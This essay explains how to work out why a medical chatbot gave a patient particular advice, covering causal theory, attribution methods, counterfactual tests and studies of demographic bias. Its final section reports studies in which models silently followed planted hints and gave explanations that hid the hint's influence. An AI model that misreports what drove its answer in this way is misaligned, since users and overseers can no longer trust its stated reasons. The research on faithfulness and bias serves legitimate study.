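Deleting a phrase to see if the advice changes is a version of the but-for test used in courts, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a well-known example in which the test fails. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore fails the test, yet we want to call her throw the cause, and not Billy's. Philosophers call this preemption. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, note that counterfactual explanations of AI systems use but-for reasoning, and so miss preemption and overdetermination.

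Preemption could happen in a chatbot too. Suppose the software scans each message for warning symptoms before the model processes it, stops at the first match and sends a standard emergency reply. The woman mentions her jaw first, so the scan stops there. Her breathlessness plays no part in the reply, but it would have triggered the same reply if she had not mentioned her jaw.

Halpern's definition, which revises one he developed with Judea Pearl, gives the right answer here. It lets us change a possible cause while holding other facts as they actually were. In the woman's case, the scan never acted on her breathlessness. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the jaw ache, she gets no emergency reply, so the jaw ache is a cause. If we remove the breathlessness instead, she still gets the emergency reply whichever facts we hold fixed, so the breathlessness is not a cause.

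What causes the OR chatbot's advice is less settled. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) applies an earlier version of the definition to a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started, and counts each as a cause. Under Halpern's revised version, the two together are the cause, and each is only part of it. *What caused what?* (2017) says this arguably gets the logic backwards, since either one alone would have started the fire. Halpern observes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under his definition.

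For the woman, this disagreement is mostly about words. She learns more from "either symptom was enough" than from any verdict on which one was "the cause". Whether either symptom was enough also affects how much an explanation has to mention. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl note that one lit match is a reasonable explanation of a fire if either of two matches would have started it, but not if the fire needed both.

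*Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) uses a measure called responsibility, which also distinguishes the OR chatbot from the AND chatbot. A feature's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other features that have to change before that feature makes a difference. With the OR chatbot, the jaw ache makes a difference only once the breathlessness is gone, so k is 1 and the jaw ache's responsibility is 1/2. With the AND chatbot, k is 0 and the jaw ache's responsibility is 1.

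Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues tested explanation methods on random logical formulas, including some in which making a variable true can count for or against the result. On those formulas, Shapley values identified the variables with the most responsibility with only 15% to 40% accuracy. The test treats responsibility as the correct answer, so it shows that the two measures often disagree, but not which one people should use.

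*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) points out that calculating responsibility does not require access to a model's internals. But without that access, the calculation cannot detect preemption. The scanning software gives the same replies as the OR chatbot to every combination of the two symptoms, so breathlessness would get a responsibility of 1/2 even though it played no part. Telling the two systems apart requires knowing the steps between the message and the reply. Woydt and colleagues present an algorithm that finds every cause under Halpern's definition, but it needs all those steps as equations, and they demonstrate it on systems of up to 15 variables.

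### Facts that matter only in combination

Suppose a chatbot recommends emergency care if a message mentions at least two of jaw ache, breathlessness and nausea. The woman mentions all three. Removing any one of them leaves two, so the advice stays the same. Each symptom has a Shapley value of 1/3, but this doesn't show that each supplied a third of a reason, because one symptom alone would have had no effect on the advice.

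In the 1960s, the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed an account of causes that suits this case. In his view, a cause is often an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. Jaw ache alone is not sufficient for the advice, but it is a necessary part of a sufficient pair, jaw ache with breathlessness. That pair is unnecessary because breathlessness with nausea would also have been enough. In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens (2007) argues that Mackie's account handles preemption better than its rivals, though he revises it heavily to fix other problems. The account suggests that an explanation for the woman should name sufficient combinations of symptoms instead of ranking single symptoms.

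Words can also combine to mean something that none of them means alone. "On the stairs" is not a symptom, but it limits the breathlessness to times when she exerts herself. Without those three words, the message could mean that she is breathless even at rest, which is more worrying. Deleting them might therefore make emergency advice more likely, but it would be wrong to conclude that climbing stairs counted as evidence against a heart attack.

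*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for individual features cannot represent even some very simple functions of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of features, four or more, an irrelevant feature can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one under some yes-or-no rules. The rules are mathematical constructions, so the proof does not show how often this happens in practice.

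### What the woman did not mention

The advice may also depend on something missing from the message. The woman did not say that the ache gets worse when she chews, or that a doctor checked her heart yesterday and found nothing wrong. Either detail might have led the chatbot to give calmer advice. An attribution restricted to her words divides all the credit among the symptoms she mentioned, so it looks complete even though it cannot include the details she left out.

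To test whether an omission caused the advice, someone has to add words to the message rather than delete them, for example by adding the sentence about chewing and checking whether the chatbot still recommends emergency care. In Halpern's framework, an omission can be a cause like any other fact if the analyst includes a variable for it. Here the variable could be what the message says about whether chewing makes the ache worse, with "not mentioned" as one possible value. But the patient left out countless other things, so choosing which omissions to test takes medical knowledge.

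### Caution and instructions that came before her message

Suppose the chatbot recommends emergency care in 60% of its replies to a message that says only "I feel unwell, what should I do?" and in 90% of its replies to the woman's message. Shapley values divide only the difference of 30 percentage points. If the jaw ache gets 15 of those points, a chart of percentage shares would show it as responsible for half of the advice, although the chatbot would have given the same advice 60% of the time if she had mentioned no symptoms.

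In the extreme case, the chatbot recommends emergency care in 90% of replies, whatever the message contains. Then nothing the patient wrote accounts for the advice, and an attribution that gives every phrase a score of zero is correct. The advice comes from a general caution the model learned in training, and someone with a sore toe would be just as likely to receive it. It might still be right for this patient, and a doctor could justify it from her symptoms.

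System instructions are different because they may have no effect without her symptoms. For example, the hidden instruction to recommend emergency care applies only when a patient reports both breathlessness and nausea. If the analyst treats the instruction as fixed, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the analyst counts it as a third feature, the instruction and the two symptoms get 1/3 each, even though the chatbot is the same.

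Researchers on causation make this choice openly, by stating which variables interest them and treating the rest as background. A fire investigator does much the same by naming a faulty wire in a report and leaving out the oxygen in the room. The woman may not care about an instruction that applies to everyone, but a safety auditor would care about it most because the company can rewrite it.

What a patient said earlier can make parts of a new message redundant. Suppose the woman told the chatbot last month that her father died of a heart attack at 58, and it stored this. The stored note and the jaw ache together might be enough for the chatbot to advise emergency care. Removing the breathlessness and nausea from her message would then not change the advice, and someone who saw only today's message would not know why.

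### The chatbot's own words, and chance

By the time the chatbot writes its advice, it may already have written something that makes the advice very likely. Suppose 90% of replies to the woman's message open with "These can be signs of a heart attack" and 10% with "Indigestion often causes nausea". After the heart-attack opening, the chatbot recommends emergency care 98% of the time. After the indigestion opening, it does so only 20% of the time. Overall, the probability of emergency advice is

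0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.902

or about nine in ten. Of the replies that do not recommend emergency care, about 82% begin with the indigestion opening. Her message is the same in every run, so it cannot explain why she got one opening and not the other.

The opening also affects what an ablation measures. If someone deletes the jaw ache from her message but keeps the heart-attack opening, the advice may hardly change, because the opening implies that she should go to hospital. If they let the chatbot regenerate its reply from the start, the opening may change and the advice with it. Even Walker and Ewetz's method, which takes earlier sentences into account, cannot represent a case where either her symptoms or the opening alone would have been enough, because it adds influences together.

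Chance is also a problem for the but-for test. Suppose a single random number between 0 and 1 decides the advice. The chatbot recommends emergency care if the number is below 0.90 for the full message, or below 0.60 for the message without the jaw ache. The woman got emergency advice, so her number was below 0.90. The jaw ache made the difference only if her number was also at least 0.60, because below that she would have got the same advice without mentioning it. The probability of this is 0.30/0.90, or one in three.

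Repeated runs can show that the jaw ache raises the probability of emergency advice by 0.30, but not whether it changed the reply she received, because that depends on a random number she never sees. A real chatbot draws at random for each token, which makes it even harder to reconstruct how it produced a particular reply.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

These reasons explain how an attribution can fail to find a cause in a particular message. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general limit on what anyone can learn from attribution scores. Its theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for the baseline. It is linear if, when one model is the sum of two others,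 the scores for the two add up to the scores for their sum. The model itself need not be linear. The theorems also require continuous inputs and a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

Even when a model has only one feature, a complete attribution method can hide how the model behaves. Consider a program that scores urgency from the number of days a patient's jaw has ached. It returns 0.10 for no days and 0.80 for two days. With a baseline of no days, any complete method must attribute the whole difference, 0.70, to that feature. On the third day, the urgency might rise to 0.90 because the pain has not gone away, or fall to 0.60 because a heart attack is less likely to cause such long-lasting pain. The attribution for two days is 0.70 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether another day would raise or lower the urgency.

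Bilodeau and colleagues prove that similar failures occur with many features. Someone who uses the scores to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour can miss the behaviour when it is present or report it when it is absent. In the worst case, the rates of correct answers in these two situations add up to no more than 1, which is what tossing a coin achieves. The results apply to describing how a model behaves near an input, finding features the model should not be using, and working out what a person could change to get a different outcome.

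*Sum-of-Parts* calls the result unsurprising, on the grounds that simple scores could hardly capture a highly complex model. That seems a little unfair, because people do use SHAP and integrated gradients to draw conclusions about complex models. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem too broadly when they write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem does not cover ablation, for example, because ablation scores need not add up to the total.

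The theorems concern the worst case, so they do not prove that SHAP is useless for a particular chatbot. They also apply less directly to text. Words are not continuous, although the embeddings that integrated gradients uses are, and Bilodeau and colleagues tested their theory on tabular data and images. Most importantly, the theorems concern what someone can infer from scores, not whether a cause exists. In the example with one feature, the duration of the pain clearly affects the urgency. The theorems therefore do not prove that nothing in the woman's message caused her advice.

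The preprint *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a separate result, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete if equally good models rank them differently. Suppose one version of a chatbot relies more on the woman's age and the next relies more on her diabetes, and both give equally good advice. A ranking that stays the same across versions must either be wrong for one version or leave the order of age and diabetes open. A computer check of the proof confirms the logic but not that the assumptions fit a given chatbot. The result does not rule out an accurate ranking for a single version.

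### What attribution can still answer

To explain a model, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, which can work better than many elaborate attribution methods. For example, someone who wants to know how a third day of pain would affect the urgency score can enter three days and look at the result.

Sarpong and Commey likewise defend attribution as meaningful relative to its assumptions, but they warn against reading most attributions as causal effects. One problem, described in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, is that methods including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients assign importance to variables that have no association with the outcome. For example, room temperature is not associated with whether a patient has a fever, but a model might use it to correct a thermometer that reads too high in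 warm rooms. A high score for room temperature would accurately reflect how the model works, but it would mislead a doctor who took room temperature as a sign of fever.

A narrow test for the woman's message would be to remove both the jaw ache and the breathlessness, keep the model version, instructions and stored notes the same, and check whether fewer replies recommend emergency care tonight. Suppose 90% of replies recommend it for the full message, about 90% still do when only one symptom is removed, whichever it is, and 30% do when both are removed. She could then be told that either symptom was enough to make emergency advice likely. The result would not show which symptom the chatbot acted on in her case, or whether its next version will treat them the same way.

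## What can be learnt by changing the patient's message?

A counterfactual test compares the advice a chatbot gives for a message with the advice it gives for an altered copy. The tester needs no access to the model's internals, so a hospital or a regulator could test a closed chatbot this way. The test is narrower than feature attribution because it measures the effect of one chosen change, rather than dividing credit for the whole answer among the parts of the message.

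### Running the test

A tester who wants to know whether the woman's diabetes affects the advice should again score whether the reply tells her to go to emergency care now, and should decide how to score borderline replies before seeing any. Many studies make the model choose a letter instead of writing an ordinary reply, which may change what it recommends. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) raises this objection to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), which found that OpenAI's consumer health tool recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 replies about two emergencies. That study's prompts required one letter from A to D, even if the chatbot would normally ask a question first.

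Next, the tester changes one fact and keeps the text natural. "I'm 61 and have type 2 diabetes" becomes "I'm 61", with the rest of the message unchanged. Writing "I'm 61 and don't have diabetes" would be a different test because it rules diabetes out, while the shorter sentence leaves in place the chatbot's default assumptions about a 61-year-old. The tester also has to remove the diabetes from any connected medical records.

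The tester then runs both versions many times and compares how often each gets emergency advice. Every run needs a new conversation, because a chatbot that can see its previous answer may react differently to the change. *Same Facts, Different Updates* examines this by asking models to allocate a medical resource between two people, then adding one sentence about a patient, with or without the model's earlier answer in view. It reports that the setup affects how the models behave. Alternating the two versions also helps, because if the company updates the model halfway through, the update affects both.

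Some testers can set the software to pick the likeliest token nearly every time, which makes the replies vary less, so fewer runs are needed. The woman's chatbot did not use this setting, however. More consistent advice is also not necessarily safer. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which used symptom descriptions in Japanese, found that such a setting made the replies more reproducible, but the model still underrated the urgency of cases with warning signs.

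### What a difference of 22 points means

Suppose the chatbot advises emergency care in 46 of 50 runs with "diabetes" in the message and in 35 of 50 without it. The rates are 92% and 70%, a difference of 22 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 50 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 50) ≈ 0.075

and the 95% interval is 0.22 ± 1.96 × 0.075, or about 7 to 37 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference, though its size remains uncertain. Smaller effects need many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, the tester would need about 200 runs of each version.

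Since the two versions differed only in whether they mentioned diabetes, the tester can say that mentioning it raises the rate of emergency advice. This is a causal claim, but only about the average effect on this model, with these instructions and this message. Mentioning it might have no effect in a message about a sore knee, or in the same message after the model is next updated.

The result also does not show that mentioning diabetes caused the reply the woman received, because that reply also depended on random draws she never sees. If the measured rates are exactly right, 92 of 100 replies advise emergency care when the message mentions diabetes. Without the mention, 70 do and 30 do not. Mentioning diabetes therefore made the difference in 22 to 30 of the 92 replies, or 24% to 33%. She would probably have got the same advice without mentioning it, even though the test found a clear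 effect.

### When single changes do nothing

If either of two symptoms would have been enough, removing one at a time shows no effect, and the tester has to remove them together. This takes four versions of the message. In this invented example, her age, diabetes and nausea stay in all of them:

| The message mentions | Emergency advice in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Jaw ache and breathlessness | 45 |
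| Breathlessness only | 44 |
| Jaw ache only | 45 |
| Neither | 15 |

Removing the jaw ache lowers the rate by 2 points and removing the breathlessness leaves it unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 60. The interaction summarises this pattern in one number, which is the rate with both symptoms, minus the two rates with one symptom, plus the rate with neither (90 − 88 − 90 + 30 = −58 points). A negative interaction means that either symptom can substitute for the other, and a positive one means that each has more effect when the other is present. The 95% interval for the interaction is about −78 to −38 points, which is wider than the interval for removing both symptoms (45 to 75 points) because it combines the uncertainty of four rates instead of two.

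The woman's message contains at least six things to test: her age, her diabetes, the three symptoms and her own suggestion that it might be indigestion. At 50 runs per version, the work grows like this:

| Versions tested | Runs for 6 facts | Runs for 12 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Full message and single removals | 350 | 650 |
| Also every pair | 1,100 | 3,950 |
| Also every group of three | 2,100 | 14,950 |
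| Every combination | 3,200 | 204,800 |

At five seconds per reply, 3,200 runs take under four and a half hours and 204,800 take nearly twelve days. A tester can save time by removing all the symptoms at once and, if the rate falls, putting them back one by one. Many comparisons also produce false alarms. With six single removals and fifteen pairs, a tester using the usual 5% threshold should expect about one apparent effect even if nothing in the message matters. Stricter thresholds make false alarms rarer but require more runs.

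Researchers with many cases can estimate several effects from fewer replies by varying several things at once. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* did this in January 2026 with 60 written cases. The researchers varied the patient's race, gender, difficulty in getting care, and whether the message included a reassuring remark, which heise online's *ChatGPT Health* describes as coming from a relative. They ran all 16 combinations once for each case, so all 960 replies helped to estimate each of the four effects. In cases where either of two neighbouring levels of urgency was acceptable, the advice shifted in 32 of 240 replies with the remark and 8 of 240 without it.

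The other three changes had no statistically significant effect, but the study could have missed a substantial one. In cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, the estimated odds that the advice was not urgent enough were 1.96 times as high for Black patients, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 7.53. The study ran each version only once, so its results describe averages over many cases and cannot explain the advice in any one of them. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examines sex and race together in emergency triage, because a model might treat Black women differently in a way that changing only sex or only race would not reveal.

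### Typos, tone and gender

Testers can also change things that should not matter. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, reworded patients' messages in nine ways meant to leave the medical content unchanged. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the tone uncertain or "colourful" (more dramatic), added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or put the text all in capitals or lower case. Some messages were questions from cancer patients, paired with summaries GPT-4 had written, and others were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. The researchers left out conditions for which gender was medically relevant.

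Four models answered every version three times: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. The smaller Llama model then read each reply and recorded whether it told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or have a test or other resource. To allow for chance, Gourabathina and colleagues also ran the original messages again and subtracted how often the advice changed with no rewording at all. Advice about managing at home still changed more often under all nine rewordings, by about 7 percentage points on average:

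| Rewording | Extra changes in advice about managing at home (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 |
| Typos | 7.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 |
| All lower case | 6.0 |
| All capitals | 5.4 |

Advice about visits and tests changed less, by about 3 points. Some of the changes were mistakes that could hurt people. Judged against clinicians' answers, the rate at which models wrongly told patients to manage at home rose by about 4 points. The models were more likely to wrongly steer women than men away from seeing a clinician. In a separate test with simulated conversations, the models' diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7 points.

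A patient who asks why she got her advice is unlikely to suspect her spelling, and a list of her symptoms ranked by importance would not include it. However, the study's results are averages over models and cases, and Gourabathina and colleagues say they show only that advice changes, not that a given rewording will reliably push it one way. The study also relied heavily on one small model, which wrote the gender and tone rewordings, scored all the replies and was one of the models tested, although the researchers checked its work by hand. The colourful rewordings are the hardest to interpret because more dramatic language can make symptoms sound worse, in which case a change of advice may be reasonable.

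To deal with that problem, a follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gave the reworded cases to doctors as well. It collected 7,356 judgements from ten physicians, none of whom saw two versions of the same case, and compared them with the answers of five models. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did. When the tone was colourful, agreement fell by 10.1 points for GPT-4o and 15.9 points for Qwen2.5-32B. An earlier paper, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), had also reported that models change their treatment advice more than clinicians do when the patient's gender or the writing style changes.

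The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority verdict was the same for both versions. Averaged over four rewordings, the models' accuracy still fell by between 1.3 points (MedGemma-27B) and 14.2 points (DeepSeek-R1-32B), with GPT-4o at 3.6. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed, partly because of how the researchers selected the cases. Most of these models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewording often made this worse. The models in the 2025 study had tended to reduce care, so a safety auditor can't assume that the next model will err in the same direction as the last. Although the follow-up appeared in September 2026, its models date from 2024 and 2025, so it is weak evidence about the newest chatbots.

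A model that never changed its advice would pass all these tests, so testers also need to make changes that should alter the advice. *MedEinst* (2026) changes one item in a patient's history from a collapsed lung to a blood clot in a deep vein, and leaves the long description of symptoms the same. A good model should then give a different diagnosis.

### Labels for race, income and sexuality

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models answer differently when the same case has a different description of the patient. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote 500 emergency cases, and two physicians reviewed 200 of them. Nine other models then answered four multiple-choice questions about each case, on urgency, further tests, level of treatment and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment. Each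 model was given every case once without a label and once with each of 23 labels for gender, race, income, housing or sexuality.

The labels had little effect on urgency. With the models combined, urgency scores for Black, unhoused and some other patients rose by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The labels affected mental health assessment by far the most. The final version, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, used 1,000 cases, each in 32 versions, and produced more than 1.7 million outputs. According to a summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often directed patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment, and more often recommended advanced imaging for high-income patients. All nine models showed these patterns.

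GPT-5, a newer model, did no better when Omar, Agbareia and colleagues repeated the test in *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025), using 500 cases, 32 labels and an unlabelled control. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, it recommended mental health screening in every case, whereas GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

Not every effect of a label is prejudice. Recommending admission for a patient without a home could be sensible, because that patient may be harder to treat as an outpatient. It is much harder to find a medical reason for screening the mental health of everyone with a particular sexuality, whatever brought them to the emergency department. But the models were answering multiple-choice questions about case notes, and it is uncertain how far the effects carry over to patients chatting in their own words.

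A badly worded change can itself affect the answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) put labels such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of 150 medical exam questions and gave them to six models. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. But one labelled question described both a 45-year-old white man and a 25-year-old woman in the same sentence, so some models may have been reacting to the contradiction. The researchers also compared each labelled answer with a single unlabelled one, at a setting that lets answers vary, and did not subtract the changes that chance alone would cause.

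### "What would change this advice?" as an explanation

The result of a counterfactual test can itself be an explanation for the patient. Suppose tests show the chatbot recommends emergency care in 92% of replies to the woman's message, but in only 20% if she adds that the ache is in a tooth that broke last week and that she is always breathless on the stairs. She can then check whether those two things are true, and a doctor can ask about them first.

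The same kind of explanation can mislead her if it leaves out the rates. "Without your diabetes, I would have given different advice" omits that 70% of replies in the earlier test still recommended emergency care when the diabetes was removed. If she would rather stay at home and hears that the advice depended on her breathlessness, she may also persuade herself that she is only unfit. A counterfactual describes how the chatbot reacts, but whether that reaction is right is a medical question. The studies of tone, for example, do not show that patients who write calmly are less ill.

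A chatbot can also state a counterfactual without testing it. If the woman asks, "Would you still send me to hospital if I didn't have diabetes?", the chatbot's answer is normally just a prediction of its own behaviour. Researchers can check such predictions by giving the model the altered input and seeing what it does.

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) tested seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. Each model answered a question, tried to rewrite the question so that its answer would change to a specified alternative, and then answered the rewritten version. In many cases, its new answer was not the specified one. In one example, a model rewrote a maths problem to make the answer 25, but the correct answer to the new problem was 22.

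*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that leading models could almost always edit an input so that their answer changed, if there was no limit on the edit, but they changed far more than necessary. When asked for the smallest edit that would work, they generally changed too little and their answers stayed the same. In the paper's example, a model rates a patient as being at risk of heart disease, and the patient is told that a blood pressure of 110 would have meant low risk. That could be true even if 135 would also have been low enough, in which case the patient would aim for a much bigger reduction than the model required. Similarly, "If you were 25 and only felt nauseous, I would have suggested an antacid" is probably true of the woman's chatbot, but she learns almost nothing from it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also checks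 whether the model changes the same evidence that people had marked as relevant.

Purkayastha and colleagues asked each model for the smallest realistic change to each medical question that would make a specified other answer correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) succeeded. One success involved the dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clots, for a man weighing 50 kg. The dose was 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units, and the model correctly calculated that doubling his weight would double the dose to 3,000. In a typical failure, a model changed a patient with an inflamed bowel from a young man to a young woman, which made no difference to its answer. Changes too weak to alter the answer accounted for 57% of failures.

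A model could answer medical questions well and still rarely produce a valid change. A version of DeepSeek R1 answered 81.6% of the original questions correctly but produced a valid change only 10% of the time. For MedGemma-27B, the figures were 87.1% and 63.3%. The task was harder than the woman's question, though, because the researchers chose the first other option on the list as the target, even if it fitted the case poorly. The researchers also used language models to judge whether the changes were realistic, and no clinician checked them.

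A chatbot may predict its own answer more reliably when the patient asks whether leaving out her diabetes would change its advice, because a yes-or-no question about one named fact is easier than writing a new case. She could check the prediction by sending the message again without the diabetes, in a new conversation, but one attempt would prove little. If the chatbot gives emergency advice 92% of the time when she mentions diabetes and 70% of the time when she doesn't, both messages would get that advice about 64% of the time, and she would wrongly conclude that her diabetes has no effect. Repeating the test would give her better evidence, but someone who may be having a heart attack should not spend time on it.

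## Do the reasons a chatbot gives match what produced its answer?

If the woman with the aching jaw asks why she should seek emergency care, the chatbot will almost certainly give her reasons. Researchers test such reasons by making a known change to the input and comparing its effect on the answer with the explanation. On medical questions, they have found that models' explanations often omit something that changed the answer and often cite facts whose removal doesn't change it. Omitting an influence is a clear fault, but citing one of those facts may not be, because the other facts in the message can be enough to produce the same answer.

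### Reasons written after the answer and reasoning written before it

Reasons that a chatbot states after giving advice cannot have influenced the advice, but the advice does influence them. If somebody edited the conversation so that the earlier reply recommended an antacid, the chatbot would probably give reasons for taking an antacid. A chatbot's stated reasons can still be accurate, but only if training has made it good at describing its own behaviour.

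A reasoning trace comes before the advice, so it can influence it. If x is the input, t is the trace and a is the advice, then

P(a | x) = Σₜ P(t | x) × P(a | x, t)

where the sum runs over every trace the model might generate. The last term contains both x and t, because the model still has the whole input available when it writes the advice. Information from the input can therefore affect the advice through the trace or directly, and the trace cannot be relied on to record what took the direct route.

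Suppose the trace for the woman's message is about her jaw and her diabetes, and the chatbot recommends emergency care with a probability of 95%. If a tester deletes the hidden instruction about breathlessness and nausea but keeps the trace word for word, the probability falls to 60%. If the tester keeps the instruction and deletes the trace instead, it falls only to 93%. The instruction had far more influence than the trace, even though it doesn't appear in the trace. Users of a closed chatbot can't run this test because they don't control the trace.

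Some of the reasoning traces that researchers use to train medical models are not records of how a model found an answer. Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025), in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, created more than 500,000 traces in English, Italian and Spanish. They gave a model an exam question, relevant material from Wikipedia and the correct answer, and told it to explore the possible answers before reaching a conclusion. The traces look like a search for the answer, but the model already had the answer when it wrote them. Training two small models on these traces still raised their scores by an average of 3.3 percentage points, so a trace can help a model answer correctly without showing how anyone arrived at the answer.

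Many products show the user only a summary of the trace, or nothing at all. A model writes the summary too, so it can omit or misstate parts of the trace, on top of anything the trace itself left out. If the trace mentions the hidden instruction but the summary reads "Considering heart-related causes", the woman will not learn about the instruction.

### Hints that change the answer

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that features of a prompt could bias a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported that models trained to write reasoning traces also leave out such influences. The 2023 prompts were designed to mislead, but later work found similar rationalisation with realistic prompts, at rates that varied widely between models (cited in Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026, *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large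 Language Models*).

Hints make a good test because the tester knows exactly what changed. If a model answers A without the hint and B with it, the hint probably made the difference, and an explanation of B that doesn't mention the hint is at best incomplete.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran this test on 100 questions from MedQA, a public set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They used OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025 and all since superseded by newer models. The prompt asked for two to four sentences of reasoning and then a letter. In some runs it also contained a line stating that a particular option was correct. These were the results when that line was wrong:

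| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Correct with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the hinted answer | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanation mentioned the hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

It may be reasonable for a model to follow such a hint, since the person who wrote the question might know the answer. The problem for a reader is that GPT-5 and Gemini presented the hinted answer as a conclusion from the medical facts. Afolabi and colleagues searched for mentions of the hint using phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler ones, although their manual spot checks agreed with the search.

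When the hint was right, the models chose the hinted answer 99% to 100% of the time, and none of their explanations mentioned the hint. That includes the explanations for the 9 to 14 answers that each model changed when given the hint. For most questions, the omission is not a serious fault, because the model would have given the same answer without the hint.

Claude was no less likely to follow the wrong hint when it mentioned the hint. It chose the hinted answer in 41 of the 51 replies that mentioned the hint and in 39 of the 49 that did not. It chose a different answer in the other ten replies that mentioned the hint, so a mention doesn't prove that the hint decided the answer.

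The woman's own message contains a milder hint, because she asks if it is indigestion. If the chatbot had agreed and given her nausea as the reason, she would not have known whether her suggestion influenced the answer. Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, tested seven models on 1,804 multiple-choice questions, using seven types of hint that included a user's suggestion, a supposed clinical guideline, a highlighted option and a reference to the model's own earlier answer. Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and people checked a sample of its judgements.

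The main measure is how often a model acknowledges a hint when it switches to the hinted answer. The printed formula instead divides acknowledged switches by all answers, but that does not fit the results. QwQ-32B, an open model trained to write reasoning traces, scored up to 84% while resisting hints better than average, which would hardly be possible if 84% of all its answers were switches to the hinted option.

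GPT-4o scored only 20% to 30%, although it was one of the two models that resisted hints best. A model that seldom follows hints may therefore still fail to mention the ones it does follow. Ji and colleagues left the other hint-resistant model, o4-mini-high, out of this comparison because it often gave no explicit reasoning. OpenAI has since superseded both models.

Acknowledgement averaged below 10% when the hint referred to the model's earlier answer. These hints rarely changed the answer, so this figure is based on fewer switched answers than the others. The result is still relevant to chatbots that store past conversations. If the chatbot told the woman last month that her jaw ache was dental, that could affect today's advice without appearing in the reasons.

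Leaving a factor out of an explanation is a fault only if that factor affected the answer. Afolabi and colleagues also showed the models three sample questions in which the correct answer was always option B, to see if they would then favour B. The models wrongly chose B in only one or two of 100 questions. No explanation mentioned the position of the answers, but position had little effect.

### Facts that the explanation cites

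Afolabi and colleagues then looked for the opposite fault, where a model cites facts that made no difference to its answer. They asked the models for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then replaced one quotation at a time in the question with a redaction marker and asked again. They call this removing a reasoning step, but they did not edit the reasoning itself, so the test shows whether the answer depended on the quoted words, not whether it depended on the written reasoning. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also normally generate a hidden trace before they reply, so they may have effectively chosen an answer before writing the visible steps.

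Only 10% to 12% of the removals changed the answer. One question describes a baby boy with light skin, silver hair and repeated infections, which suggest a rare immune disorder called Chediak-Higashi syndrome. A model's first step quoted "recurrent bacterial infections". With those words redacted, the next sentence still stated that he had been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections, so the model still had the fact. More generally, Jiang and colleagues note that removing one step cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that the remaining text repeats. Because of this overdetermination, the 10% figure probably understates how many of the cited facts the models used.

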